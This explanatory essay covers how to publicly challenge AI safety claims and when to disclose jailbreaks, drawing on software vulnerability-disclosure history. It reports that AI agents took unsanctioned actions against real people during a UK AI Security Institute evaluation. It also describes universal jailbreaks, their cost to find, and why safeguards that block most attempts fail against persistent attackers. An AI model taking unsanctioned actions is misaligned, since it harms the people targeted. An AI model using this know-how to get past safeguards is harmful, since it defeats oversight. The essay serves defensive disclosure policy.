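# How to challenge an AI safety claim in public without helping people break the system

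## Why proving a system unsafe can hand over the means to misuse it

A safety claim is a statement that a system will not do some specified harm, or that nobody can easily make it do so. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) make such claims when they release a model, and buyers, journalists and governments rely on them. Independent researchers test the claims and sometimes find one false, but the clearest proof that a system is unsafe may also work as instructions for misusing it. Software security researchers have faced a version of this problem for decades. It has become pressing in AI as models have become able to help with computer intrusion and, possibly, with weapons.

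Suppose a developer announces that its new model will not help anyone with a certain dangerous task. A critic says it will, and the developer asks for evidence. The critic then posts instructions for getting the model to help, including the exact prompt. This settles the argument quickly because anyone who doubts the critic can try the prompt, but anyone who wants the dangerous help can use it too.

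### The terms of the argument

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop harmful use or behaviour. Developers usually use several together. Anthropic lists four cybersecurity safeguards for its Claude Fable 5 model, released in June 2026: training the model to behave safely, classifiers (separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests), controls on who gets access, and monitoring. Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail as an adversary would. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its safeguards should block.

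A universal jailbreak works across most harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons or hacking, whereas some jailbreaks work for only one request. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), a talk on his team's testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies likens a universal jailbreak to a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information, as opposed to a model producing something toxic once. Definitions vary, so a headline about a universal jailbreak needs to be checked for which one it uses. In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the non-profit FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal when it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain. In *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, uses the word for jailbreaks that work across many different requests, potentially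 in unrelated domains.

Uplift is how much more harm someone can do with a piece of information or a tool than with the best alternative already available. Anthropic illustrates it with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw then, the uplift would have been large, because the example assumes no other tool could have found it. The same discovery today would give an attacker no uplift, because every scanner detects the flaw. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, bases its draft rating of jailbreaks on the same idea, but it warns that a score of zero does not mean a jailbreak is harmless, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

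Finally, an open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. Its developer cannot recall or repair the copies that people have already taken.

### Why one counterexample is enough

The strongest safety claims have the form "no one can make this model do H", where H is some harm. Such a claim covers every possible input, so a single input *p* that makes the model do H refutes it, however many other inputs fail to.

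A developer cannot prove a system safe as decisively as a critic can prove it unsafe. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research explains this asymmetry for computer security in general in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016). A single observed failure shows that a system does not avoid a given bad outcome, but no observation can show that it always will, because the failure may not have happened yet. A formal proof helps only as far as its assumptions hold, including assumptions about what an attacker cannot do.

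FAR.AI systematically combined more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and ran 1,500 of the resulting attacks against each of four leading models. On 29 July 2026 it announced that it had found no universal jailbreak in two of them, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which put the cost of finding one by that method above $14,200. Yet *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), an essay dated 3 August, mentions a universal jailbreak that had drawn cyberattack assistance from GPT-5.6 Sol. Gleave heads FAR.AI, so rivalry does not explain the difference. The two reports are consistent, because a failed search supports the useful but much weaker claim that these attacks did not work, rather than the claim that no attack can.

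Careful developers make weaker claims for this reason. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) gives a sample argument whose main claim is only that an AI assistant does not increase risk, through a given class of pathways, above some threshold. The evidence comes from a qualified red team, paid large sums for getting past the safeguards, and from a model that turns the team's results into a conservative estimate of risk a month ahead. Refuting such a claim takes more than one jailbreak, because the critic has to show that the estimate was wrong, for example by showing that success took far less effort than the red team's results implied. The effort needed does vary enormously. Davies reported in December 2025 that every frontier system his institute had tested could still be broken, but that for some models the time needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within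 six months. These findings refute the claim that no one can break the systems, but whether people can *readily* do so is still open to argument.

*Guarantees in Security* (2024) treats counterexamples as the normal way for claims about security to improve, because each one forces a better version of the claim. It draws on Karl Popper, who held that scientific theories advance through falsification, and Imre Lakatos, who described mathematical theorems as developing through proofs and refutations.

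The asymmetry also limits what a critic can prove. According to Herley, nobody can refute a statement such as "any system without measure X is insecure", because that would take a system that lacks X and is known to be secure. So a jailbreak shows that the existing safeguards were insufficient, but not that the critic's preferred extra safeguard is necessary. Herley adds that he had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident.

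### Why the convincing counterexample is the dangerous one

A safety claim is false if even one harmful *p* exists, but an audience wants a reason to believe that it does, and the best reason is to run *p* and see the result. A refutation that anybody can repeat doesn't depend on the critic's reputation or the developer's honesty, but it also gives attackers a working *p*.

Withholding the evidence also causes problems, as the Fable 5 affair showed. CNAS recounts that within days of the model's release, US officials received reports that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it. Anthropic described a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", for which it said it had only "verbal evidence". The administration cited a "highly credible trusted partner". The Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic cut off public access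 entirely. At the end of June the two sides still disagreed about how serious the flaw was, and outsiders had no way to settle the question. Publishing the jailbreak might have ended the dispute quickly, but anyone could then have used it. Anthropic has since put the model back into service.

A critic can publish less than the working input. The weakness is a property of the system and exists whether or not anyone has noticed it. A description of the weakness can be anything from one sentence naming the harm that got through to a full explanation of the method. A proof of concept is a working demonstration that someone can exploit the weakness. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks has separate scores for "discoverability", how easily an attacker can obtain a technique, and "ease of weaponization", how much effort and skill it then takes to produce a working attack. A detailed description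 makes the technique easier to obtain, and a proof of concept can also remove most of the work of turning it into an attack.

An attack on a language model can consist of plain text, so a sufficiently exact description of it is already a proof of concept. With ordinary software, someone usually has to write code to turn the description into an attack.

### Who reads a public description

The developer needs the full detail to repair the flaw, but that detail doesn't have to be public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually implement a fix once they learn of a jailbreak, and that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They also quote Google's less optimistic view that fixing such issues "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Other developers have an interest too, since a jailbreak for one model may work on theirs.

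Users cannot fix the weakness, but they can stop relying on the model for sensitive work, add their own checks or switch to a competitor. To do that, they need to know that the weakness exists and how bad it is, and knowing the method adds little. Regulators can demand a fix or restrict access. CNAS wants US agencies to reproduce reported jailbreaks and try them on other companies' models before deciding how to respond. Officials would need the method for this, but they too could receive it privately.

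It is hard to inform other researchers safely because they need the method to repeat the experiment, catch the critic's mistakes and find out whether the weakness is more general. The critic doesn't know most of them, so open publication is the easiest way to reach them. But it also easily reaches attackers, who can use the jailbreak until it is fixed and then try it on other systems. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks for offensive work. How much an attacker would gain from a given description depends on what they already know.

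The last readers are AI systems. Developers train models on public text, so a later model may absorb a published description and reproduce it for someone who asks. A model can also work from a report that a user gives it. Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes build software exploits from public vulnerability reports or security patches, so it blocks Fable 5 from generating exploits automatically. It is far less clear how much a published account of a *jailbreak* adds to what a model can do for an attacker.

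### What publication costs and what silence costs

Publishing proof that a system is unsafe can help people misuse it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want much more disclosure than there is now, but even they say a powerful jailbreak is not safe to post openly, because people could use it to extract dangerous information before the developer patches the model. Data on software flaws give some idea of the size of the effect. Kenna Security, a security vendor, and the Cyentia Institute traced 473 flaws that attackers exploited in 2019. SC Magazine reports that when exploit code came out before the patch, attackers got a 47-day head start on defenders. For an open-weight model, the head start may never end, because old copies stay in circulation.

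A critic who stays silent about a flaw can leave users exposed, because others may find it without the critic's help. In FAR.AI's tests, automated random search with no human steering found 63 universal jailbreaks on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI estimated that finding a working one with a basic set of attacks cost roughly $58 on Grok and $278 on Gemini.

Silence also lets false claims stand. Until recently, there was little evidence to test them against. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* observes that developers had described their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a model with its predecessor. Silence also removes the pressure on developers to fix flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear guidance on building a chemical weapon.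 He received only an automated reply. Futurism reports that when the researchers Fire and Rokach warned several developers about a universal jailbreak, some never answered and others said the matter fell outside their bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws.

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) found that disclosing a flaw made vendors 137% more likely to patch it, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. A later study by Kenna and Cyentia looked at the release of working exploit code. It found that releasing exploits before a patch did not create a sense of urgency among companies, according to Help Net Security's summary, *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*. One reading that fits both findings is that disclosing a flaw speeds its repair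 and that adding the exploit mostly helps attackers. The evidence is too thin to rely on heavily, because the second study is correlational and both are about conventional software.

Anthropic cites the security community's long-standing view that responsible disclosure helps defenders more than attackers. That view developed around flaws that vendors can patch. Whether it holds for jailbreaks depends a good deal on how quickly developers can fix them, which Google and its critics disagree about.

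### The decisions, in order

Publishing the details of a safety flaw sometimes does more harm than withholding them and sometimes less, so a person who knows of one has to weigh the particular case. The order of release matters because a critic can always add detail later but can't take back what is already public.

1. What evidence does the argument need? A claim that "no one can" may fall to much less than a working jailbreak.
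2. How much would a description help an attacker, given what is already public? True information can be hazardous in several ways, and a copyable method is only the most obvious.
3. Who should hear first? Usually someone who can repair the flaw, and sometimes several developers at once.
4. How long should the critic wait? Software security has settled on deadlines, for reasons that may or may not carry over.
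5. How much should the critic then publish, and how will anyone believe a account that leaves out the method?
6. What if no fix is coming, because the developer will not act or because the model is open-weight and beyond recall?

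## How software security decides when to publish a flaw

Software researchers have argued for decades about when to publish a security flaw. Most now tell the vendor (the company or project that makes the software) first, wait for a fix or a deadline, and then publish the details. Their reasons matter more for AI than their exact deadlines, because the reasons depend on facts about software that may not be true of a language model.

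### From secrecy to a compromise

On 2 November 1988 a graduate student named Robert Morris released a self-replicating program onto the internet. Within hours it had infected an estimated 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 connected computers, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Two people who had worked on the response urged the head of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) to create a team on call around the clock. This led to the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University, which Communications of the ACM dates to 14 November. Its Coordination Center, CERT/CC, still handles reports of flaws. DARPA (1988) announced the team that December and asked it to help find and repair security flaws, arguing that no single organisation could keep enough expertise in-house. The announcement set no rule about when the public should learn of a flaw.

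In practice, software vendors often decided when to publish a flaw, and they chose secrecy. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who writes about security, made the case against them in his 2007 essay *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*. He recalls that researchers at first sent details to vendors privately, but the vendors ignored them, and some threatened to sue if the researchers went public. Researchers then announced that flaws existed without giving details, and the vendors called the flaws "theoretical". By his account, vendors started fixing flaws only when researchers published the full details.

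His explanation is economic. A flaw mostly hurts the people who use the software, so the vendor treats it as a public relations problem and has little reason to spend money on a flaw nobody has heard of. Publication makes that problem worse, and the vendor can end it only by patching the flaw quickly. He adds that attackers are good at finding flaws themselves, so secrecy doesn't keep them ignorant.

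Vendors reasonably objected that full disclosure tells attackers about a flaw at the same moment as everyone else. In 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called the practice "information anarchy" and asked researchers to stop arming hackers. Schneier (2001), in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, described this as part of a Microsoft campaign to restrict information about flaws.

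The compromise was to give the vendor time to fix a flaw before researchers published it. Its inventors called this "responsible disclosure", though "coordinated disclosure" is now the more common name. Schneier approves of it only because researchers can still threaten to publish. He thinks vendors would go back to ignoring researchers who gave up that threat.

This leaves open who controls the date. For more than a decade, Google's researchers let vendors set it, on the theory that publishing any flaw before it is fixed exposes users needlessly. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019), the Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. The team uses "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" only for that older arrangement, which it contrasts with its own deadlines. Other people use the term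 for both, so two researchers who promise coordinated disclosure may mean different things.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and working exploits

People who favour openness in security often appeal to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 argument that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows exactly how it works, as long as the key remains secret. Engineers now apply this principle to security in general, usually by saying that "security through obscurity" does not work.

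Kerckhoffs's principle covers what designers should assume about their attackers, not what critics should publish. A login system should stay secure when its source code is published, but that doesn't justify publishing the users' passwords or a program that gets past the login page. Publishing the design of a system that meets the principle doesn't harm its users. If a system doesn't meet it, a working exploit will hurt its users until the vendor repairs the flaw, even though the vendor should have designed the system better.

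A jailbreak is likewise good evidence that an AI safeguard depended on nobody finding the right input. The developer can't defend the safeguard by saying the critic should have kept quiet, because a competent attacker might have found the weakness too. But the critic can demonstrate the weakness without publishing the jailbreak, by letting a few trusted testers repeat the result.

### Ninety days, then thirty

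Google Project Zero sets the best-known deadline, called the "90+30" rule. A vendor has 90 days from the report to release a fix. If it does, the team publishes the technical details 30 days after the fix, which gives users time to install it. If it doesn't, the team publishes them when the 90 days end.

On 23 July 2026, Google Project Zero reported a flaw in Windows to Microsoft. Such a report contains a detailed technical description and the deadline, in this case 21 October. At this stage, only team members can read the entry in the team's database. The vendor has to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is, and write and test a patch. The researchers can help, and sometimes propose the patch themselves. Project Zero's public tracker, *Reporting Transparency*, lists the Windows flaw as fixed on 11 August, after 19 days, and the first user's device as protected the same day. A vendor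 normally publishes an advisory with the patch, which names the affected versions and explains how to get the fix. Most flaws also receive a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, which gives everyone a shared way to refer to them. Under the rule, the full report on the Windows flaw was due to become public by 10 September.

Under ISO/IEC 29147, the international standard on vulnerability disclosure, vendors should give outsiders a way to report flaws, stay in touch with those who do, and publish advisories. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers how a vendor investigates and repairs a flaw internally. Neither sets a general deadline for repairs, so researchers usually set one in their own policy or negotiate it with the vendor.

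The team has rules for cases that go less smoothly:

- If the vendor commits to a fix within 14 days of the deadline, the team may wait for it. It still publishes by day 120.
- If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days.
- If the vendor says it will not fix the flaw, the team publishes the details and treats the matter as an ordinary bug, with an assessment of the vendor's response.

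Vendors nearly always meet these terms. By 29 July 2025 the team had published 95 of 2,131 flaws without a patch, so vendors had fixed 95.5% in time. Of the 1,927 flaws since the grace period began in February 2015, vendors had fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 during the extra 14 days. Google had extended the deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases. It extended one to 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, a set of flaws in processors from several manufacturers.

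These figures describe a well-funded team at one of the world's largest companies. A vendor who receives a deadline from Google knows that Google will keep to it and that journalists will notice. Google Project Zero concedes that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without a timeline. An unknown researcher who sets the same 90-day deadline may not get the same response.

AI companies now also find flaws in other people's software, partly with AI tools, and they need their own rules for disclosing them. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) takes a different approach from Google's. A security engineer checks each finding before OpenAI reports it to the vendor, with a proof of concept where possible. OpenAI then keeps the matter private, commits to no strict timeline, and usually publishes only with the vendor's consent. It may publish without consent in some circumstances,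 such as when there is evidence that attackers are exploiting the flaw, or when the vendor is unreachable or has failed to act with proper diligence. It may also go to government bodies that handle such reports.

This policy is closer to the one that Google's researchers abandoned, though with broader exceptions. Its flexibility is somewhat useful when automated tools can produce more reports than a volunteer maintainer can handle in 90 days. But the vendor cannot know when OpenAI will decide that it is no longer being diligent, so the threat of publication, which Schneier thinks essential, is vaguer. OpenAI expects the policy to change substantially as security testing becomes more automated.

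### Announcing that a flaw exists

In July 2025 Google added a step at the start of the process. Tim Willis of Project Zero explained that a fix often takes a long time to reach users even after the original vendor has written it, a delay he calls the "upstream patch gap" (Willis, 2025). He gives the example of chipset and driver makers, whose code ends up in other companies' products. A chipset maker may have a patch ready that the phone maker has not yet included, which leaves the phone's owner exposed.

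Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team now announces who received the report, which product it concerns, when it was filed and when the deadline expires. The team withholds technical details, proof-of-concept code and anything else it thinks would materially help someone find the flaw. Companies further down the supply chain learn that they should ask their supplier about a patch. Willis argues that this doesn't help attackers, because everyone already knows complex software contains flaws.

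In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier (2025) likes the added pressure on vendors but points out that an announcement with no indication of severity could cause unnecessary panic. He also objects that Google is not neutral, since it benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products.

The tracker partly addresses the second worry. On 3 November 2026 it listed six flaws that had passed their deadline without a fix, and five were in Google's own Android and Pixel products, which is some evidence that the team applies the rule to its employer. The tracker provides less evidence on whether the trial works. For about four fifths of the fixed flaws, it lists the date when the first user's device was known to be protected as "unknown", and the trial is meant to shorten the delay before that date.

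Schneier's worry about panic looks more serious for AI, as the Fable 5 affair showed. A software team can announce that "a flaw exists in Windows" and expect little reaction. An announcement that "a jailbreak exists in this model" may move markets or governments, so it probably needs a severity rating that a third party has checked. Attackers may also learn slightly more from it. Nobody learns much from hearing that a universal jailbreak exists where FAR.AI could find one for $58, but if a search has cost thousands of dollars and found nothing, an attacker who hears that someone succeeded learns that it is worth continuing.

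### Evidence on patches and attacks

If the argument for publication is right, vendors should patch faster when a flaw is public. In the final version of their patching study, published in 2010, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website, to compare how soon vendors patched public flaws and those still private. Disclosure made a patch nearly two and a half times as likely at any given moment, as in the 2006 version. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects moved faster than closed-source companies. Flaws were not disclosed at random, so part of the difference may come from the kind of flaw that becomes public early.

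Google Project Zero reports that one vendor responded 40% faster over seven years and that another released security updates twice as often. Google chose these examples itself, and the vendors may have improved for other reasons, but the examples fit the result from 2010.

Attacks increase once a flaw is public, as advocates of secrecy predict. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) describes a study first presented in 2012. A zero-day attack exploits a flaw that is not yet public. Such attacks are hard to study because nobody is looking for them at the time, so the researchers worked backwards. They took flaws that had since become public, identified the malicious files that exploited them, and searched the download histories of 11 million computers running Symantec's security software to see when those files had first appeared.

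Researchers found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure between 2008 and 2011. Nobody had previously known that 11 of these were exploited before disclosure. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before the flaw became public, and the longest lasted 30 months. Attacks on 15 of the 18 flaws reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers in the study. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

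Both sides can use these results. Secrecy didn't protect the people attackers were targeting during those 312 days, who couldn't defend themselves against a flaw they didn't know about. But publication turned quiet attacks on a few people into attacks on a great many. If the choice were between a few hundred victims over another year and a worldwide wave of attacks next week, the case for waiting would be strong.

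But the study doesn't show that this is the choice. Its sample contains only flaws that attackers had already used, so it can't be used to estimate how often attackers know of a flaw before researchers do. An increase in attacks also doesn't mean an equal increase in successful ones, because disclosure leads to patches and antivirus signatures too. Bilge and Dumitras warn that the durations are best read as lower bounds. Their method also missed an average of eight zero-day flaws a year that Symantec's analysts had identified.

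More recent data come from VulnCheck, a security company that records flaws when it first sees evidence that someone has exploited them. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 2026*, counted 884 such flaws in 2025. Attackers had exploited 28.96% of them on or before the day the CVE entry appeared, up from 23.6% the year before. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that the share fell to 23.43% in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, the median time from CVE publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. About 200 flaws were known to be exploited within 31 days of publication, roughly the usual number, even though the total number of published flaws has been growing.

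These percentages are shares of exploited flaws, and most flaws are never exploited. The CVE date is also an imperfect stand-in for the day a flaw became public, as Garrity acknowledged in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026). Still, the figures suggest that users who take a month to install a patch are taking a real risk. The US cybersecurity agency CISA now recommends patching in as little as three days in some cases, according to VulnCheck.

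Google Project Zero waits 30 days after a fix is released before publishing the details of a flaw. It argues against waiting much longer, until nearly everyone has updated, because skilled attackers take patches apart and quickly work out what the flaw was, whatever the researcher withholds. Defenders rarely have time to do the same, so withholding the details after a fix keeps them ignorant for longer than the best attackers. It does hold back less skilled attackers, which is presumably why the team waits 30 days rather than publishing immediately.

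Whether to publish a working exploit along with the flaw is a separate question. Google Project Zero releases proof-of-concept code but argues that such code is almost never ready to use. A real attack on a modern system usually requires linking several flaws, and the team typically publishes one of them. Anyone able to build the rest could generally have built the whole attack without the team's help.

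### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

That last argument fails for many jailbreaks, because people who could never have found the prompt themselves can still use it once it is public. So even someone who thinks Google is right to publish its proof-of-concept code should hesitate to publish a working jailbreak.

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a more general version of this point in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They were responding to a dispute over GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in 2019. OpenAI withheld the larger versions because of possible misuse and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Its critics also borrowed from that field. One student who had replicated the model objected that software embargoes often last about a month, whereas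 OpenAI was waiting several months. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, argued that researchers need access to such tools to guard against them.

Shevlane and Dafoe think both sides relied too heavily on the comparison with software. They ask how much a publication helps attackers, which depends on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. They also ask how much it helps defenders, which depends on whether a good defence exists and how easily it can spread. For software flaws, the answers tend to favour publication. A patch often takes only weeks to write, removes the flaw completely and reaches users automatically, and attackers have a decent chance of finding the flaw themselves.

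Publishing a flaw helps defenders less in some other fields. A published design for a uranium centrifuge wouldn't help anyone build better shelters against a nuclear attack. In 2003 the researcher Matt Blaze showed how to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key, and there was no simple remedy short of replacing the locks. Schneier (2003), in *Locks and Full Disclosure*, argued for publication using the same case. He wrote that locksmiths and criminals had known the technique for over a century, but nobody had discussed it in public. Publication let building owners make an informed choice about their locks, but it probably also told some new burglars about a weakness that most owners were never going to fix.

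Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing in AI would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in software. Their main reason is that AI misuse tends to exploit social weaknesses rather than flaws in code. For example, criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone exploited people's trust in familiar voices, which no vendor can patch.

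This reason does not fully apply to jailbreaks. The paper is about publishing AI research, such as methods and trained models, whereas a jailbreak is in some ways more like an ordinary software flaw, in that a particular company is responsible for it. If the model runs on the company's own servers, a repair takes effect for everyone at once, as it does on a website, without users having to update. Fixes therefore spread more easily for hosted models than for most software, but less easily for open-weight models.

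The 30-day clock starts when a fix is available, but for a hosted model, people may not agree on what counts as a fix or know whether it works. Software patches are sometimes incomplete, and Google Project Zero has worked with vendors on several that were, but a software vendor can usually identify the faulty code and change it. An AI developer may block the reported input, or a family of similar ones, and still not know how much of the weakness remains. Publishing the method 30 days later could then give attackers a good starting point. Before the clock starts, someone other than the developer should test whether variations on the reported jailbreak still work.

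Google Project Zero by default reports a flaw only to the vendor who must fix it, and it declines to share reports with other organisations. It has found that wider sharing under embargo increases the risk of leaks, slows down patches and leads to arguments about who should be included. But if a jailbreak works on models from four companies, each has to write a fix, and publishing 30 days after the first company's repair would expose the customers of the other three. CERT/CC's model suits this case better because it can bring all the affected vendors under one embargo, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an equivalent body for AI. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes identifiers for AI safety hazards to complement CVE numbers, which would let people check whether two developers had fixed the same hazard.

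The obvious reply to Shevlane and Dafoe is that people once said similar things about software, and openness made software safer anyway. They accept that disclosure often helps software security, and they explain it by the ease of patching. That explanation is incomplete because, according to Schneier, vendors could have patched their products all along and did so only when publication forced them to. In their 2020 paper, Shevlane and Dafoe mostly analyse what a given piece of knowledge does for attackers and defenders, and say much less about how the prospect of publication changes a company's behaviour beforehand. If AI developers ignore private reports, as xAI apparently did with Barton-Cooper's, the incentive argument applies to them as well.

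It does, however, support making a credible threat to publish something embarrassing by a fixed date. In software, the publication had to include the technical details, because vendors dismissed anything less as theoretical. An AI developer could try the same response, but that would be harder if an independent tester had already reproduced the jailbreak and was willing to say so on the record. The critic could then keep up the pressure without publishing the prompt.

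## Finding the least evidence that refutes a safety claim

The wording of a safety claim determines how much evidence it takes to refute it, so a critic should settle the wording before collecting any. "Our model is safe" is too vague to refute. If a critic presents a jailbreak, the developer can reply that the harm was minor, that the attacker was unusually skilled or that nobody had promised perfection. The critic is then tempted to produce something more alarming. Much milder evidence may refute a precise claim, and sometimes the developer's own published numbers are enough.

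### Restating the claim

A claim is ready to test once it answers five questions.

1. Which system and version? In August 2026 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol, but people using Sol in the Codex coding tool or ChatGPT Work stayed on the July version, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*. The safeguards matter as much as the model. During one evaluation at the UK AI Security Institute, or AISI for short, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in two of them, but it was running without its cyber classifiers, so the incident is no evidence about whether those classifiers work.
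2. Which harm? Davies reported that getting help with biological misuse took five hours, whereas other harmful content took ten minutes.
3. Which attacker? An ordinary user sees only a refusal. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, some outside testers could also read the reasoning of the AI system that screens its answers.
4. How much effort? This covers hours, money and computing power. "Nobody can do it" and "nobody can do it in a day for $1,000" need very different refutations.
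5. What rate of failure, and out of what? OpenAI forecasts that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns of ordinary conversation with Sol will break its harassment policy. Most of those users aren't trying to break the model, so the figure says little about people who are.

"Our model is safe from hackers" might be restated as the claim that the version released on 1 July, with all its public safeguards on, will complete no more than 5% of a fixed list of prohibited hacking tasks for a skilled attacker with an ordinary account, forty hours and $5,000. An independent tester who stays within those limits and gets the model to complete 10% of the list has refuted the claim. The public needs to know the limits, the score and who checked it, but not the prompts.

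Developers rarely volunteer this much detail, so critics can publish their interpretation of the claim they are testing and invite the developer to correct it. If the developer replies that it never claimed that much, its customers learn that the claim is narrower than the critics' interpretation.

### Four common claims

| Claim | What refutes it | What the public needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| "It cannot do this task" | One verified success | The result, with the time, tools and computing power allowed |
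| "It is safer than earlier models" | A worse score than the earlier model on the same test | Both scores and the test conditions |
| "It blocks 99% of attacks" | A higher failure rate on the attacks that the claim covers | The numbers of attempts and successes, and how the tester chose the attempts |
| "We found no jailbreaks in testing" | Evidence that the testers did find one | The test records; a new jailbreak refutes only the inference that none exist |

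None of these requires the critic to publish the method, but someone competent has to see it before the public can rely on the result.

A claim that a model cannot do a task is about its abilities, so testing the claim may not require a jailbreak, because an authorised tester can run the model with its safeguards off. OpenAI says that in cybersecurity tests GPT-5.6 Sol was "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets". Such a claim usually assumes that the testers gave the model enough time and computing power. AISI has found that raising the limit on computing power changes measured capability, so one verified success at a higher limit could be enough to refute the claim.

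A success refutes a safety claim only if it falls within what the claim covers. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. AISI took this as evidence that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside them, which doesn't refute OpenAI's statement about hardened targets.

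Comparisons with earlier models often omit the total number of harmful requests. OpenAI says Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. If the old safeguards stopped 2 harmful requests in every 100, the new ones would stop 20 and miss 80. Some of the increase may also come from blocking harmless work, which OpenAI acknowledges can happen.

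A critic can sometimes use a developer's own tables to refute a comparative claim. On severe biology prompts, OpenAI rated 94.3% of Sol's responses as not unsafe, down from 95.8% for GPT-5.5. This drop is enough to refute a claim that every layer of protection improved, but not OpenAI's broader statement that its safeguards are the most robust yet, because the test covered only the model's own refusals, without the classifiers that run alongside it.

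A safety claim can also be true for one harm and false for another. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the full report on FAR.AI's tests, compares Grok 4.3 with its successor, Grok 4.5. The attacks an expert put together included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more. The claim that Grok 4.5 was "safer than the last version" was therefore true for biology but false as a general statement.

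A claim that one model is harder to break than another can be true even if both can be broken. Davies's team took longer to break some systems, but still broke them. A more capable model also doesn't automatically resist attacks better. Davies found that capability scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks.

### What "blocks 99%" means for a persistent attacker

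Suppose a safeguard blocks each attempt 99% of the time, regardless of how earlier attempts went. The chance that it blocks 100 attempts in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so an attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance is about 50% after 69 attempts and reaches 95% after 299.

A critic can use this calculation to refute the claim that a persistent attacker will probably fail, while still accepting the developer's figure. The critic needs no new attack but must assume that one success is enough and that the attempts are independent.

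Real attempts are often not independent, so assuming that they are can overstate or understate the risk. If a filter always treats identical requests the same way, repeating a blocked request won't help the attacker. A developer may also suspend the account before the hundredth attempt, and OpenAI says that it restricts or bans accounts in some cases. But attackers also learn from their failures, which makes later attempts more likely to work.

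The 99% may also be an average over attacks with very different success rates. If 99 kinds of attack never work and one always does, an attacker who tries all 100 will find the one that works and can then use it every time, which reduces the block rate for that attacker from 99% to zero.

Safeguards are more effective against an attack that has to get past them many times in a row. If an attack takes 20 steps, and each has an independent 90% chance of getting past the safeguards, the whole attack succeeds only about 12% of the time. OpenAI makes a similar argument about cyber misuse, which it says takes dozens to hundreds of turns. It argues that if each turn needs a separate jailbreak, the effort required of the attacker grows exponentially. That assumption fails for a universal jailbreak, which the attacker can find once and reuse at every step. OpenAI says this is why it concentrates on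 blocking universal jailbreaks.

Critics can get the denominator wrong too. OpenAI reports that its monitoring system caught 80.6% of the cases in a cybersecurity evaluation. This doesn't mean that one attack in five succeeds, because OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases, many of them borderline, and the figure leaves out the model's own refusals.

### What "none found" means

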